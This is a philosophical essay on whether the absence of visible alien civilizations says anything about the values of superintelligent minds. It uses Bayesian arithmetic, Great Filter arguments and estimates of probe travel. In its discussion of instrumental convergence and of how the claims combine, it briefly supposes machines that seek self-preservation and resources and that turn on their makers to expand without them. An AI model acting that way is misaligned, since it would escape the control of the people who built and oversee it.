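# What the absence of visible alien civilizations implies about the values of superintelligent agents

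## The missing civilizations and three claims about advanced minds

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the size and age of the universe, which seem to leave plenty of room for intelligent life, and the absence of any sign of it beyond Earth. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, many older than the Sun, and a civilization with a modest head start on humanity would have had time to cross it. Astronomers have mostly treated the absence of visible civilizations as evidence about how often life begins and how long it lasts once it becomes intelligent. Some philosophers and AI researchers also treat it as evidence about motives. If advanced civilizations exist and none of them spreads, then perhaps very capable minds end up not wanting to. That would matter to anyone who expects humans to build a superintelligence, a mind that reasons far better than any person.

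### From a lunch at Los Alamos to the Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, most likely in the summer of 1950. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* collects letters from Fermi's three lunch companions, who agree on the question, almost word for word, but on little else. Edward Teller remembered laughter and perhaps a remark about the great distances between inhabited places. Herbert York remembered the conversation in more detail. He recalled that Fermi went through the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. To explain why they hadn't, York recalled, Fermi suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible, that civilizations might always judge it not worth the effort, or that they might not last long enough.

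Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, takes those suggestions to show that Fermi doubted interstellar travel and never doubted that aliens exist. But York warned that he was "much hazier" about these closing remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. York was surer about Fermi's calculation that we ought to have had visitors, which is already most of the paradox. Gray has a stronger case about the published argument, which someone else made 25 years later.

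Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He supposed that a species sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and that each colony later sends out ships of its own. With no pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as a voyage takes, the time would double. Hart rounded this up to two million years. The Galaxy is roughly ten billion years old, 5,000 times as long, so if aliens exist and haven't arrived yet, the first of them must have set out within the last two million years. Hart thought that would be too great a coincidence.

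Hart also considered the possibility that aliens could visit Earth but choose not to, for example because they prefer spiritual contemplation. He objected that this explanation would have to apply to every civilization at every stage of its history, because civilizations change and the preferences of one don't predict those of another. He concluded that humans are the first civilization in the Galaxy.

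In 1980, as Gray recounts, Frank Tipler imagined sending machines instead of colonists. Each would have about human intelligence and could build copies of itself. He calculated that with present-day rockets they could explore or colonize the Galaxy in under 300 million years. That is much longer than Hart's ships would need, but only 3 percent of the Galaxy's age. Tipler's proposal also shifted the question somewhat, from what aliens want to what their machines do. Gray remarks that the machines would have to follow orders for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving. The astronomer Carl Sagan, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books, thought an advanced civilization would stop its intelligent machines from expanding through the Galaxy. People still debate versions of this idea, and Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*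 describes a preprint by Sergey Ivliev on aliens who have handed their exploring over to superintelligent AI.

*The Great Silence* (Brin 1983) gave the absence its other common name. It argued that if ships can settle other stars at speeds well below that of light, then spacefaring species or their machines should pervade the Galaxy. Writers have since used the phrase loosely. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), it covers both missing signals and missing artifacts, which are not equally good evidence. By Gray's count, radio surveys of much of the sky had covered about 0.3 gigahertz of a window that runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz, so a lack of radio messages proves little. An expanding civilization is harder to miss, because it would come here or alter stars that astronomers already watch. The part of the silence that bears on motives is therefore that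 nobody has seen an expanding alien civilization in the sky or found one in the Solar System.

The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what has to happen for dead matter to become such a civilization. He listed nine steps: the right star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, "where we are now", and an explosion of colonies. None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have reached the last step, so something along the way must be very improbable. Hanson called it the Great Filter. It could consist of several moderate obstacles. If there were eleven, and one candidate in a hundred got past each, the chance of passing them all would be 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. With 10<sup>21</sup> stars, the expected number of successes would be 0.1.

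Whether the silence is evidence about alien motives depends on where the filter lies. If it is early, meaning behind humanity, few civilizations ever arise, so the silence is no guide to what they want. If it is late, many civilizations reach our stage but almost none expand. Hanson worried mainly about disasters, so he counted signs of alien life as bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the worse our chances of getting further. But civilizations could also survive and stay at home, as several astronomers had said. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who expected a galaxy of "stable highly ethical and spiritual civilizations", and dismisses the idea as closer to wishful thinking than to social science.

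### The three claims

Value convergence is the claim that sufficiently advanced agents come to share final values, whatever their origin. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. If the claim is true, a human, an alien with a completely different body, and a machine built by either would all end up caring about the same things once they were intelligent enough.

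People argue for this in different ways. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, denies that an alien race could have evolved a morality radically different from ours. Papagiannis argued that only civilizations that give up material growth survive their crisis, so the survivors resemble one another. Aeon's *How the discovery of extraterrestrial life would change morality* argues that if life turns out to be everywhere, explaining why we see no one would require "normative non-naturalism", the view that there are facts about what is good or right which are not part of the natural world. This would explain the silence only if aliens discover those facts and act on them.

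Richards's route to shared values is the least useful for machines, since a machine has no evolutionary past of its own. None of the routes explains the absence of visible civilizations unless the shared values happen to rule out visible expansion. The stronger claim that they do is called convergence on restraint.

Obedience to creators is the claim that superintelligent systems do what the beings who built them want. Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that if designers can give a machine a goal it will stably pursue, anyone who knows who is building it and what they want can predict something about its behaviour before it exists. We can't predict from obedience alone what superintelligent systems would do in space, because that depends on what their builders want.

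Expansion by default is the claim that most advanced agents will spread to gain resources, whatever their final goals. The word "default" leaves room for exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists acquiring resources as a drive, which it defines as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

### Shared means and shared ends

Expansion by default rests on instrumental convergence, which is distinct from value convergence despite the similar name. It is the thesis that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. The means Bostrom lists are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them stop for fuel. Lane's *Self-Preservation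 and Information* applies the thesis to aliens and argues that any technological civilization would seek self-preservation and resources, whatever its ultimate goals.

Convergence on final goals is different from convergence on the means of achieving them. Bostrom's examples of odd final goals include calculating the digits of pi and making paperclips. Two machines with those goals would have no final goal in common, yet both could use matter and energy without limit, and an observer a few thousand light-years away might not be able to tell them apart. A sky full of expanding civilizations would therefore have been poor evidence that advanced minds share values.

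Instrumental convergence also doesn't by itself imply expansion by default. An agent with a reason to gather resources may have a stronger reason to refrain, or may find an easier way to get what it wants. Bostrom himself cautions that convergent reasons don't make an agent's particular actions easy to predict.

His other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, bears on value convergence. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts, and even that a fully rational agent would be motivated by them. But an agent could still be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

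If Bostrom is right that intelligence doesn't determine final goals, this weakens the argument that advanced minds will converge on the same values by discovering moral truth, at least in versions where intelligence is supposed to be enough. It doesn't rule out other routes to convergence, because orthogonality is a thesis about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds that it implies nothing about how easy it would be to build a mind with a given goal. Even if every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, evolution or the dangers of advanced technology could allow only a few to last.

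### How the claims combine

The claims about shared values, obedience and expansion by default can't be sorted by whether they predict an empty sky or a full one. Value convergence, for example, could predict a full sky. If all advanced minds came to believe that they ought to create as many happy lives as possible, they would fill every galaxy they could reach. The absence of visible civilizations is evidence against that version of the claim.

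Obedient machines might also expand or stay home, depending on whether their makers are ambitious or want to be left in peace. Sagan roughly had the peaceful case in mind, in which the machines stay home however useful other stars might be to them. Disobedience wouldn't by itself keep machines at home, because a machine that has turned on its makers still has goals, and if most goals lead to expansion by default, it would spread without its makers.

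Some combinations of these claims conflict. Advanced agents can't expand by default if nearly all of them share values that forbid expanding. If machines converge on certain values whatever their origin, they will obey their creators only where the creators already want what those values require.

### Updating on silence

Bayesian updating is the standard way to work out how much an observation should change your belief in competing hypotheses. You might wonder, for example, whether anyone lives in the flat above yours. You think it is probably either vacant or let to an ordinary tenant, with a small chance that it is let to a tenant who never makes a sound. You listen for an evening and hear nothing. An ordinary tenant would be that quiet about one evening in five. You multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a silent evening under that hypothesis, then rescale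 the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a silent evening | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant flat | 50% | 100% | 78% |
| Ordinary tenant | 45% | 20% | 14% |
| Tenant in socks | 5% | 100% | 8% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Silence is five times as probable from a vacant flat as from an ordinary tenant, so a silent evening shifts the odds between those two fivefold towards vacancy. A tenant in socks is as likely to be silent as a vacant flat, so that ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at ten to one however many evenings you listen.

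An ordinary tenant corresponds to an expansionist civilization, one that spreads to other stars and visibly changes what it occupies. The tenant in socks corresponds to a civilization that, like others, has converged on restraint. The silent evening makes an ordinary tenant less likely. It raises the probability of the tenant in socks from 5 to 8 percent, but it raises the probability of an empty flat by far more. If the landlord then says that somebody does live there, vacancy is ruled out, and the probability of the tenant in socks given the same silent evening is 36 percent instead of 8.

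We have no inside information about how common civilizations are in the Galaxy. The closest we have is the fact that ours exists, and philosophers disagree about how to use it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some chosen reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should give more weight to possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions about how common civilizations are.

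### The order of the steps

Inferring the values of advanced minds from the absence of visible civilizations first requires working out what each claim predicts. The claim that advanced minds share values fits a sky full of visible civilizations as well as an empty one until someone specifies those values. The next step is to establish what astronomers could have detected, because failing to see an expansion that no telescope would have picked up is not evidence against a theory that predicts it.

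The next step is to estimate how many civilizations could have arisen. Without that estimate, we may be inferring the behavior of civilizations that never existed. The estimate depends on how we reason from our own existence, because two people who agree on all the biology can still reach different numbers if one uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the other uses the self-indication assumption (SIA).

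There is little point in testing expansion by default, value convergence and obedience, each on its own evidence, until that is done. The silence can only shift their prior probabilities, so a claim that was very unlikely beforehand will stay very unlikely. The last step is to look for other causes of the silence. Distance, bad timing and extinction could all keep civilizations out of sight even if they shared no values, and an argument that ignores these causes will wrongly attribute their effects to shared values.

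## Stating the claims so that they predict something

A claim about what advanced minds value doesn't, on its own, predict what we would see in the sky. For example, every advanced civilization might hand its largest decisions to a rational artificial intelligence. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that this could end large-scale expansion, if civilizations expand mainly for prestige, romance or other irrational reasons. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that AI would change how civilizations make such decisions, but still expects some of them to spread, because a rational machine would want copies of its civilization's life and knowledge around other stars in case of disaster at home, and small robotic probes could put them there using few resources. Popov and Ivliev both describe a rational machine but disagree about what it would want, so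 calling it rational isn't enough to predict whether its civilization would spread.

Many respectable theories also need added assumptions before they predict anything specific. The laws of optics don't predict when an eclipse will happen without the positions of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. *What is wrong with intelligent design?* (2007) sets out the philosopher Elliott Sober's use of this comparison against the view that a designer made living things. Astronomers can check where the Moon is, but nobody has independent grounds for saying what the designer wanted or could do, so predictions from that view rest on guesses.

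Superintelligent aliens are like the designer in this respect. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that Sober's standard is too strict, because it would also rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. If that's right, we may guess at what aliens want. But each guess should come with a probability, and a claim that depends on several guesses starts out less likely than any of them.

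### What a claim has to include

A claim about values predicts something about the sky only if it specifies what the values are, whether the agents can expand, how many agents are exceptions, and whether we would see the expansion.

The claim that advanced minds converge on the same values leaves open which values they share. Someone might give convergence a probability of 40 percent and think that, if it happens, there is a one in four chance that the shared values rule out visible expansion. Convergence on restraint is then 10 percent likely. If the shared values lead to visible expansion in the other 30 percent, the silence counts against that kind of convergence. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the silence supports "convergence" without specifying the values.

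Agents also have to be able to do what they want. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) assumes that the most mundane explanation physics allows is the most likely, and considers limits on how far technology can develop. If nobody can build a working starship, the sky will look empty whether or not civilizations want to expand. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that civilizations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, and that we can't rule out slower-growing ones because they wouldn't have reached Earth yet. Such a civilization might want to settle the whole Galaxy but not have got very far.

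Even if alien civilizations exist, we might not notice them. Hanson pointed out that advanced life might live mainly in dark matter, or might build things that happen to look like natural stars. Ivliev's probes would weigh about ten kilograms each and cruise at one percent of the speed of light, with perhaps one in each star system. Telescopes would be unlikely to detect them, although he thinks that even one old civilization of this kind should have left something in or near the Solar System.

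Radio signals are the clearest example of how much this matters. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled the chance that we would have received a signal from another civilization since our own Space Age began. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median over a wide range of assumptions was under 0.42. It was under 0.06 if life on those planets usually takes as long as ours did to reach space. At 0.06, we would hear nothing 94 percent of the time even though other civilizations were transmitting. We would certainly hear nothing if nobody were transmitting, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.94, or about 1.06, and silence barely changes the odds. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) makes the same point about searches in general, that listening may not be a meaningful test if we would almost certainly have missed every source.

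The table below assumes that civilizations are common, that they can travel between the stars, and that we would notice if they visibly changed the places they occupied.

| Claim | Expansive version | Predicted sky | Restrained version | Predicted sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value convergence | Advanced minds all come to want something that takes a lot of matter and energy | Visible expansion almost everywhere | Advanced minds all come to hold values that rule out visible expansion | Silence |
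| Obedience to creators | Machines do what their builders want, and some builders want to expand | Visible expansion by those builders' machines | Machines do what their builders want, and every builder wants them to stay home | Silence, provided that no builder is an exception |
| Expansion by default | Most agents spread to gain resources and visibly change what they occupy | Visible expansion from many places | Most agents want more resources, but find enough near home or spread unobtrusively | No visible civilizations, perhaps small probes nearby |

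If civilizations are rare, every version predicts silence.

The restrained version of expansion by default is coherent because the argument from shared means doesn't say how an agent will pursue those means. Lane thinks that self-preservation and the need for resources would lead an advanced civilization to remove threats to its existence and collect information. It could do a good deal of both without altering any stars. People usually expect a sky full of visible civilizations because they also assume that more matter and energy are nearly always worth having, however much an agent already has.

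### How many exceptions are too many

The abundance, N, is the number of other civilizations that arose near enough and early enough for us to have noticed their expansion. If each decides independently and has the same chance f of expanding visibly, then each stays quiet with probability 1 − f, and all N stay quiet with probability (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. When f is small, this is very close to e<sup>−Nf</sup>. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies the same approximation to stars instead of civilizations, and estimates the chance of an empty galaxy at about e<sup>−N</sup>, where N is the expected number of civilizations.

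With 1,000 civilizations and an f of 0.01, we should expect about ten to expand. The probability that none does is roughly one in 23,000, even though 99 percent of civilizations do not expand.

The probability of silence depends on the product Nf, the expected number of expansionist civilizations. Silence is likely only if that number isn't much above one. For an even chance of silence, no more than about one civilization in 1,400 can be inclined to expand if there are 1,000 civilizations, and no more than about one in 1.4 million if there are a million. Under this uniformity requirement, a motive explains the silence among many civilizations only if almost none of them is an exception.

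The same requirement applies to disasters. Sandberg and colleagues remark that the paradox would remain largely unresolved if only 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Great Filter*, argued that climate change might kill 100 million or even 900 million out of every billion civilizations, but it won't kill all but one. Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, applies the requirement to the whole list of traditional explanations. He argues that given a million civilizations, each perhaps more different from the rest than kangaroos are from squid, we would have noticed if even one had remade everything across a billion light-years.

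*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2016) expresses the Great Filter as a limit on the product of three numbers: how many planets could support life, the chance that such a planet produces something like present-day humanity, and the chance that this goes on to become a civilization visible across the universe. The first two multiplied together give roughly the abundance, N, and the third is the expanding share, f. A small product can come from a small N or a small f, and we can't tell which from the silence.

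The expanding share is also hard to keep small, because it includes every civilization that expands at any point in its history and, as Hart said, civilizations change. Suppose that in any given thousand years a civilization has a one in 100,000 chance of starting to expand. After a million years, the chance that it has done so is about one in a hundred, which is the f of 0.01 that made silence so improbable.

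The claim also covers everyone within a civilization. Hanson argued that a few individuals are enough to fill a new niche, even if the rest are uninterested. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, other peoples kept exploring. Even the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought surviving civilizations would lose their taste for conquest, said the change had to apply "with very high precision" to every individual.

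Superintelligence might weaken the argument from history. If machines run a civilization and protect their goals from change, its decision to stay home could last far longer than any human policy, and each new millennium would no longer be a separate chance to change course. But protecting goals within each civilization wouldn't make a thousand civilizations want the same thing, and any that started out wanting to expand would be more persistent.

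### One cause or a thousand

The formula (1 − f)<sup>N</sup> assumes that civilizations decide independently. Suppose each of 1,000 civilizations has an even chance of staying home. The chance that they all stay home is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> if they decide independently, but 1 in 2 if they are certain to all make the same choice.

More generally, let c be the probability that some shared cause keeps every civilization at home. The probability of silence is then c + (1 − c)(1 − f)<sup>N</sup>, which never falls below c, however large N is. Sandberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. In one calculation, they suppose there is an even chance that technology allows this at all and that, if it does, a civilization has a one in a hundred chance of managing it. If it is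 possible, at least one civilization in 100,000 would almost certainly have succeeded. The probability of finding none is still about a half, because if it is impossible, the number of tries makes no difference.

Astronomers have used a similar idea to judge explanations of the silence. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) follows Brin in calling it non-exclusivity, and recommends explanations that need few separate local causes. If every civilization destroys itself in its own nuclear war, many independent events have to turn out the same way. By contrast, a gamma-ray burst, an enormous flash of radiation from a dying star or a stellar collision, could cause mass extinctions over a large part of the Galaxy at once. According to Science Frontiers, Brin found only two proposals consistent with what we observe by this test, which he named "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust".

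Shared values could be a common cause in this sense. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently advanced mind will discover and act on, then a thousand civilizations that stay home for that reason haven't chosen independently. We therefore can't dismiss convergence on restraint by multiplying a thousand small probabilities together, because that calculation assumes independence. Hart's objection that a social explanation would have to hold for every civilization has this weakness. The objection is reasonable when the explanation is a mere habit, such as a liking for contemplation, but someone who believes in value convergence has a reason to expect every civilization to behave alike. That reason may be a bad one, but Hart's argument doesn't show that it is.

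The opposite and more common mistake is to take a motive that might suit one culture of one species and apply it to every culture of every species, without explaining why they should all be alike. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) named this the "monocultural fallacy" in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. Their examples include aliens who don't wish to travel, have wrecked their climate, or have become absorbed in computer simulations. The motive would need to apply in only a few cases if there had only ever been a few civilizations, but Wright and colleagues answer that this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which was already Hart's conclusion.

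A common cause also has to work nearly every time. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) argues that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for the Great Filter because some civilizations would get lucky. A dangerous technology is a better candidate, but only if virtually all advanced civilizations discover it and its discovery almost always ruins them. Similarly, for a value to explain the silence, virtually all advanced minds would have to recognize it, and recognizing it would almost always have to keep them from expanding. If each of these conditions holds 99 percent of the time, about 20 civilizations in every thousand would still not be held back. The claim therefore has to be extreme to explain the silence at all, which should lower the probability we give it before looking at the sky.

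Superintelligences that obey their creators would have goals as varied as their creators' goals. Obedience alone therefore can't explain why all of them would stay home. They would do so only if all their creators wanted them to.

Uniform behaviour can also come from enforcement, without agreement. Hanson describes a first civilization with a strong central government that wants the universe to keep its natural appearance and enforces this on every later civilization. One civilization's values then determine how the whole sky looks, whether or not any other civilization shares them. He thinks this would require faster-than-light travel, since otherwise other expansionist civilizations would start expanding before the conservationists could reach them.

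### A worked example

A small calculation combines these claims. Suppose civilizations are rare (N = 0) with probability 0.7 and common (N = 1,000) with probability 0.3. Suppose also that advanced civilizations behave in one of three ways. They may expand by default (f = 0.5), have mixed motives so that only one in a hundred expands (f = 0.01), or have converged on restraint so that none does (f = 0). Assume that these three possibilities have prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that we would notice any expansion.

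Expansion by default gives silence only if civilizations are rare, because 1,000 coin tosses won't all come up the same way. Its chance of silence is therefore 0.7, the probability of rarity. For mixed motives the chance is 0.7 plus 0.3 times 0.00004, which is still about 0.7. Convergence on restraint gives silence whether or not civilizations are rare, so its chance is 1. Multiplying each starting probability by its chance of silence gives 0.42, 0.21 and 0.10, which add up to 0.73. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with the probability of rarity cut to 0.01.

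| Behaviour | Before | Chance of silence (rarity 0.7) | After | Chance of silence (rarity 0.01) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion by default, f = 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 | 57.5% | 0.01 | 5.5% |
| Mixed motives, f = 0.01 | 30% | 0.70 | 28.8% | 0.01 | 2.8% |
| Convergence on restraint, f = 0 | 10% | 1 | 13.7% | 1 | 91.7% |

If we start out thinking that civilizations are probably rare, the silence hardly changes what we should think about their behaviour. The probability of restraint rises only from 10 to 13.7 percent, while the probability that civilizations are rare rises from 70 to 96 percent. If they are rare, we would expect silence whatever their values, so the probability of restraint stays at 10 percent. If they are common, the silence makes restraint practically certain. The 13.7 percent is the average of these two cases, weighted 96 to 4.

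Mixed motives start and finish at half the probability of expansion by default. Among a thousand civilizations, silence is practically impossible whether each has a one in a hundred chance of expanding or a one in two chance, even though a civilization with the smaller chance sounds much closer to a restrained one.

This evidence raises the probability of value convergence in general even less than it raises that of restraint. If convergence began at 40 percent, with 10 for restraint and 30 for shared values that favour expansion, it ends at about 42.5 percent, because the loss for expansive values nearly cancels the gain for restraint.

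If rarity starts with a probability of 0.01, the same silence and the same starting views about behaviour give restraint a probability of 92 percent. Someone who leaves out the rarity hypothesis and assumes that a thousand civilizations exist would get 99.99 percent. Arguments from the silence to shared values often sound compelling because they begin by assuming that the Galaxy is full of civilizations.

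### Why the probability of rarity matters so much

Both results follow from one rule, in which r is the probability that civilizations are rare. If advanced minds expand by default, the probability of silence is r + (1 − r)(1 − f)<sup>N</sup>. With many civilizations, the second term is close to zero, so the probability is about r. If advanced minds have converged on restraint, the probability of silence is 1. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of restraint against default expansion by about 1/r. If r is 0.7, the factor is about 1.4, and odds of 1 to 6 become about 1 to 4. If r is 0.01, the factor is about 100, and the same starting odds become about 17 to 1.

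Raising the number of civilizations in the common case from a thousand to a billion would change neither result, because silence is already almost impossible with a thousand. Evidence that civilizations might be extremely numerous therefore matters only insofar as it makes us less willing to believe that there are none.

Published estimates allow very different values of r. Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at about 38 percent. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reworks their figures and gets 26 percent, then lowers this to 2.4 percent by arguing that there is a limit to how improbable civilizations can be. If we use these estimates as values of r, the silence multiplies the odds of restraint by 2.6 on the highest, which would raise the probability of restraint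 from 10 percent to 23 percent, and by about 42 on the lowest, which would raise it from 10 percent to 82 percent. Which estimate is better supported depends on biology and astronomy, and r could change again depending on how we allow for our own existence.

The value of r has to be the probability before anyone looks at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues also give figures between 39 and 85 percent for the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, but these already take the silence into account. Using one of them as r would count the same evidence twice, making r too large and biasing the result against restraint.

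What we can infer from the silence depends heavily on how common civilizations are likely to be, which nobody knows well. Verendel and Häggström found a similar problem when they asked whether discovering alien life would be bad news for humanity's chances of colonizing the universe. The answer depends critically on the probabilities one starts with. Astronomy's *Why we aren’t alone in the universe — but might as well be* (2024) describes a philosopher's proposal that many alien civilizations exist and wisely keep to themselves. This is a reasonable inference from the silence for someone with strong independent grounds for thinking that civilizations are common. Without those grounds, the proposal assumes that many civilizations exist, which is the claim that most needs an argument.

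The rule assumes that rarity is the only other explanation of the silence. If something else might have kept the sky silent, the calculation must include its probability. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish two ways of missing civilizations that exist. The first is that we overlook them one by one. Suppose we have a one in ten chance of noticing each expansion. With expansion by default and a thousand civilizations, about 500 are expanding and we would still notice some, so the conclusion barely changes. With mixed motives, only about ten are expanding, and the chance of noticing none rises from 0.00004 to 0.37.

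We might also be unable to recognize any alien civilizations, for one shared reason. When rarity had a probability of 0.01, restraint came out at 92 percent. If there is also a one in five chance that advanced civilizations expand in some way our instruments can't detect, the chance of silence under expansion by default rises from 0.01 to 0.21. The factor of 100 favoring restraint then drops to about 5, and the probability of restraint falls to 35 percent.

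## Checking what expansion would look like and what searches have excluded

The one in five chance that civilizations expand in a way our instruments can't detect was only an illustration. To estimate it better, we need to know what expansion physically requires and which signs of it astronomers would have noticed.

### Crossing the distances

Hart's point that ships could cross the Milky Way in a small fraction of its age holds even for ships much slower than his. Ivliev estimates that a probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would need ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) quotes estimates of 50 million to one billion years for settling the whole disc with slow ships, which is at most a tenth of that age.

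Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether a civilization could spread to other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature already does, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform.

Their plan starts with a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns. Based on that comparison, they assume a replicator would weigh 30 grams, including the artificial intelligence that runs it. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980 using much more cautious assumptions.

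A launcher at home can give the replicator its speed, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket that changes its speed by Δv,

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)]

where c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and m<sub>1</sub> is the mass left afterwards. Because the masses sit inside a logarithm, each further gain in speed multiplies the fuel. A fission engine with an exhaust at 4 percent of light speed needs a probe of about 31 tons to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light. From 80 percent of light speed it would need 32 million tons. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of engine to a speed it can handle.

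Dust can also destroy a probe. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. "Eternity in Six Hours" calculates that about one probe in thirty would survive the longest journeys, so it assumes forty are sent to each galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough.

The energy comes from a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors orbiting a star. The physicist Freeman Dyson first wrote of a "spherical shell" in 1960, but according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) he soon explained that he meant a swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building one from Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining, and the mined material would become more collectors to power further mining. If each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years.

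| Braking engine | Speed | Mass at launch | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the collectors are one-third efficient, the launcher is half efficient, and the Sun's whole output goes into the project. On arrival, each replicator would build its own Dyson sphere and send probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of copies would reach nearly every star.

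Nobody has built anything like this replicator or can show today that a machine would still work after coasting for a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about the efficiency of the engines and the amount of dust. If the fission engine were half as efficient as they suppose, the rocket equation would raise the mass at launch from 31 tons to about 9,400, though the launches would still take less than a week of sunlight. More dust would be a bigger problem, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. With ten times as much dust, the thirty or so probes for each of the farthest galaxies would become about 700 trillion, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. With a 500-ton replicator, collecting the energy for the launches would take 11,400 years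 instead of six hours, which is still short compared with the journey.

These doubts matter much less for travel within one galaxy. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in half a day. We can be fairly confident that a long-lived industrial civilization could cross the Milky Way, but much less confident that it could reach other galaxies.

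### Nobody here and nobody out there

The silence combines two observations that people often conflate. No alien civilization has occupied the Solar System, and we have not seen one expanding anywhere else. These observations cover different places and times.

The first is evidence about every civilization that could have reached us by now. Within the Milky Way, that includes any that set out at 1 percent of light speed more than about ten million years ago. This cutoff excludes only the last thousandth of the Galaxy's history. If travel between galaxies is possible, the evidence covers far more civilizations. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found that probes leaving two billion years ago at half the speed of light would have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, the count is 388 million.

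How confident we can be that no aliens have reached the Solar System depends on what they would have done here. Mercury is still in its orbit and nothing blocks the Sun, so nobody has carried out Armstrong and Sandberg's plan here. A dormant probe would be much harder to rule out. According to Ivliev, Freitas made the search for alien artefacts a research programme of its own. Nobody has found one, but the probes might weigh ten kilograms, or thirty grams, and nobody has searched the surfaces of moons and asteroids closely enough to exclude objects that small.

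The second observation covers places from which nobody has had time to reach us, but it shows them as they were in the past. Suppose a civilization in a galaxy 100 million light-years away begins to expand in all directions at half the speed of light. The first sign of it reaches us after 100 million years and its ships arrive after 200 million, so somebody on Earth could watch it coming for 100 million years. At 80 percent of light speed that period shrinks to 25 million years, and at 99 percent to one million. A very fast expander is therefore nearly always either not yet visible or already here, and if it were already here, we might not exist to observe it.

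Olson (2017) shows in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that when the first light from an expanding civilization reaches us, its frontier has already covered a fraction of the distance to us equal to the frontier's speed divided by the speed of light. At 90 percent of light speed, the frontier is nine-tenths of the way here when we first see the civilization starting to expand.

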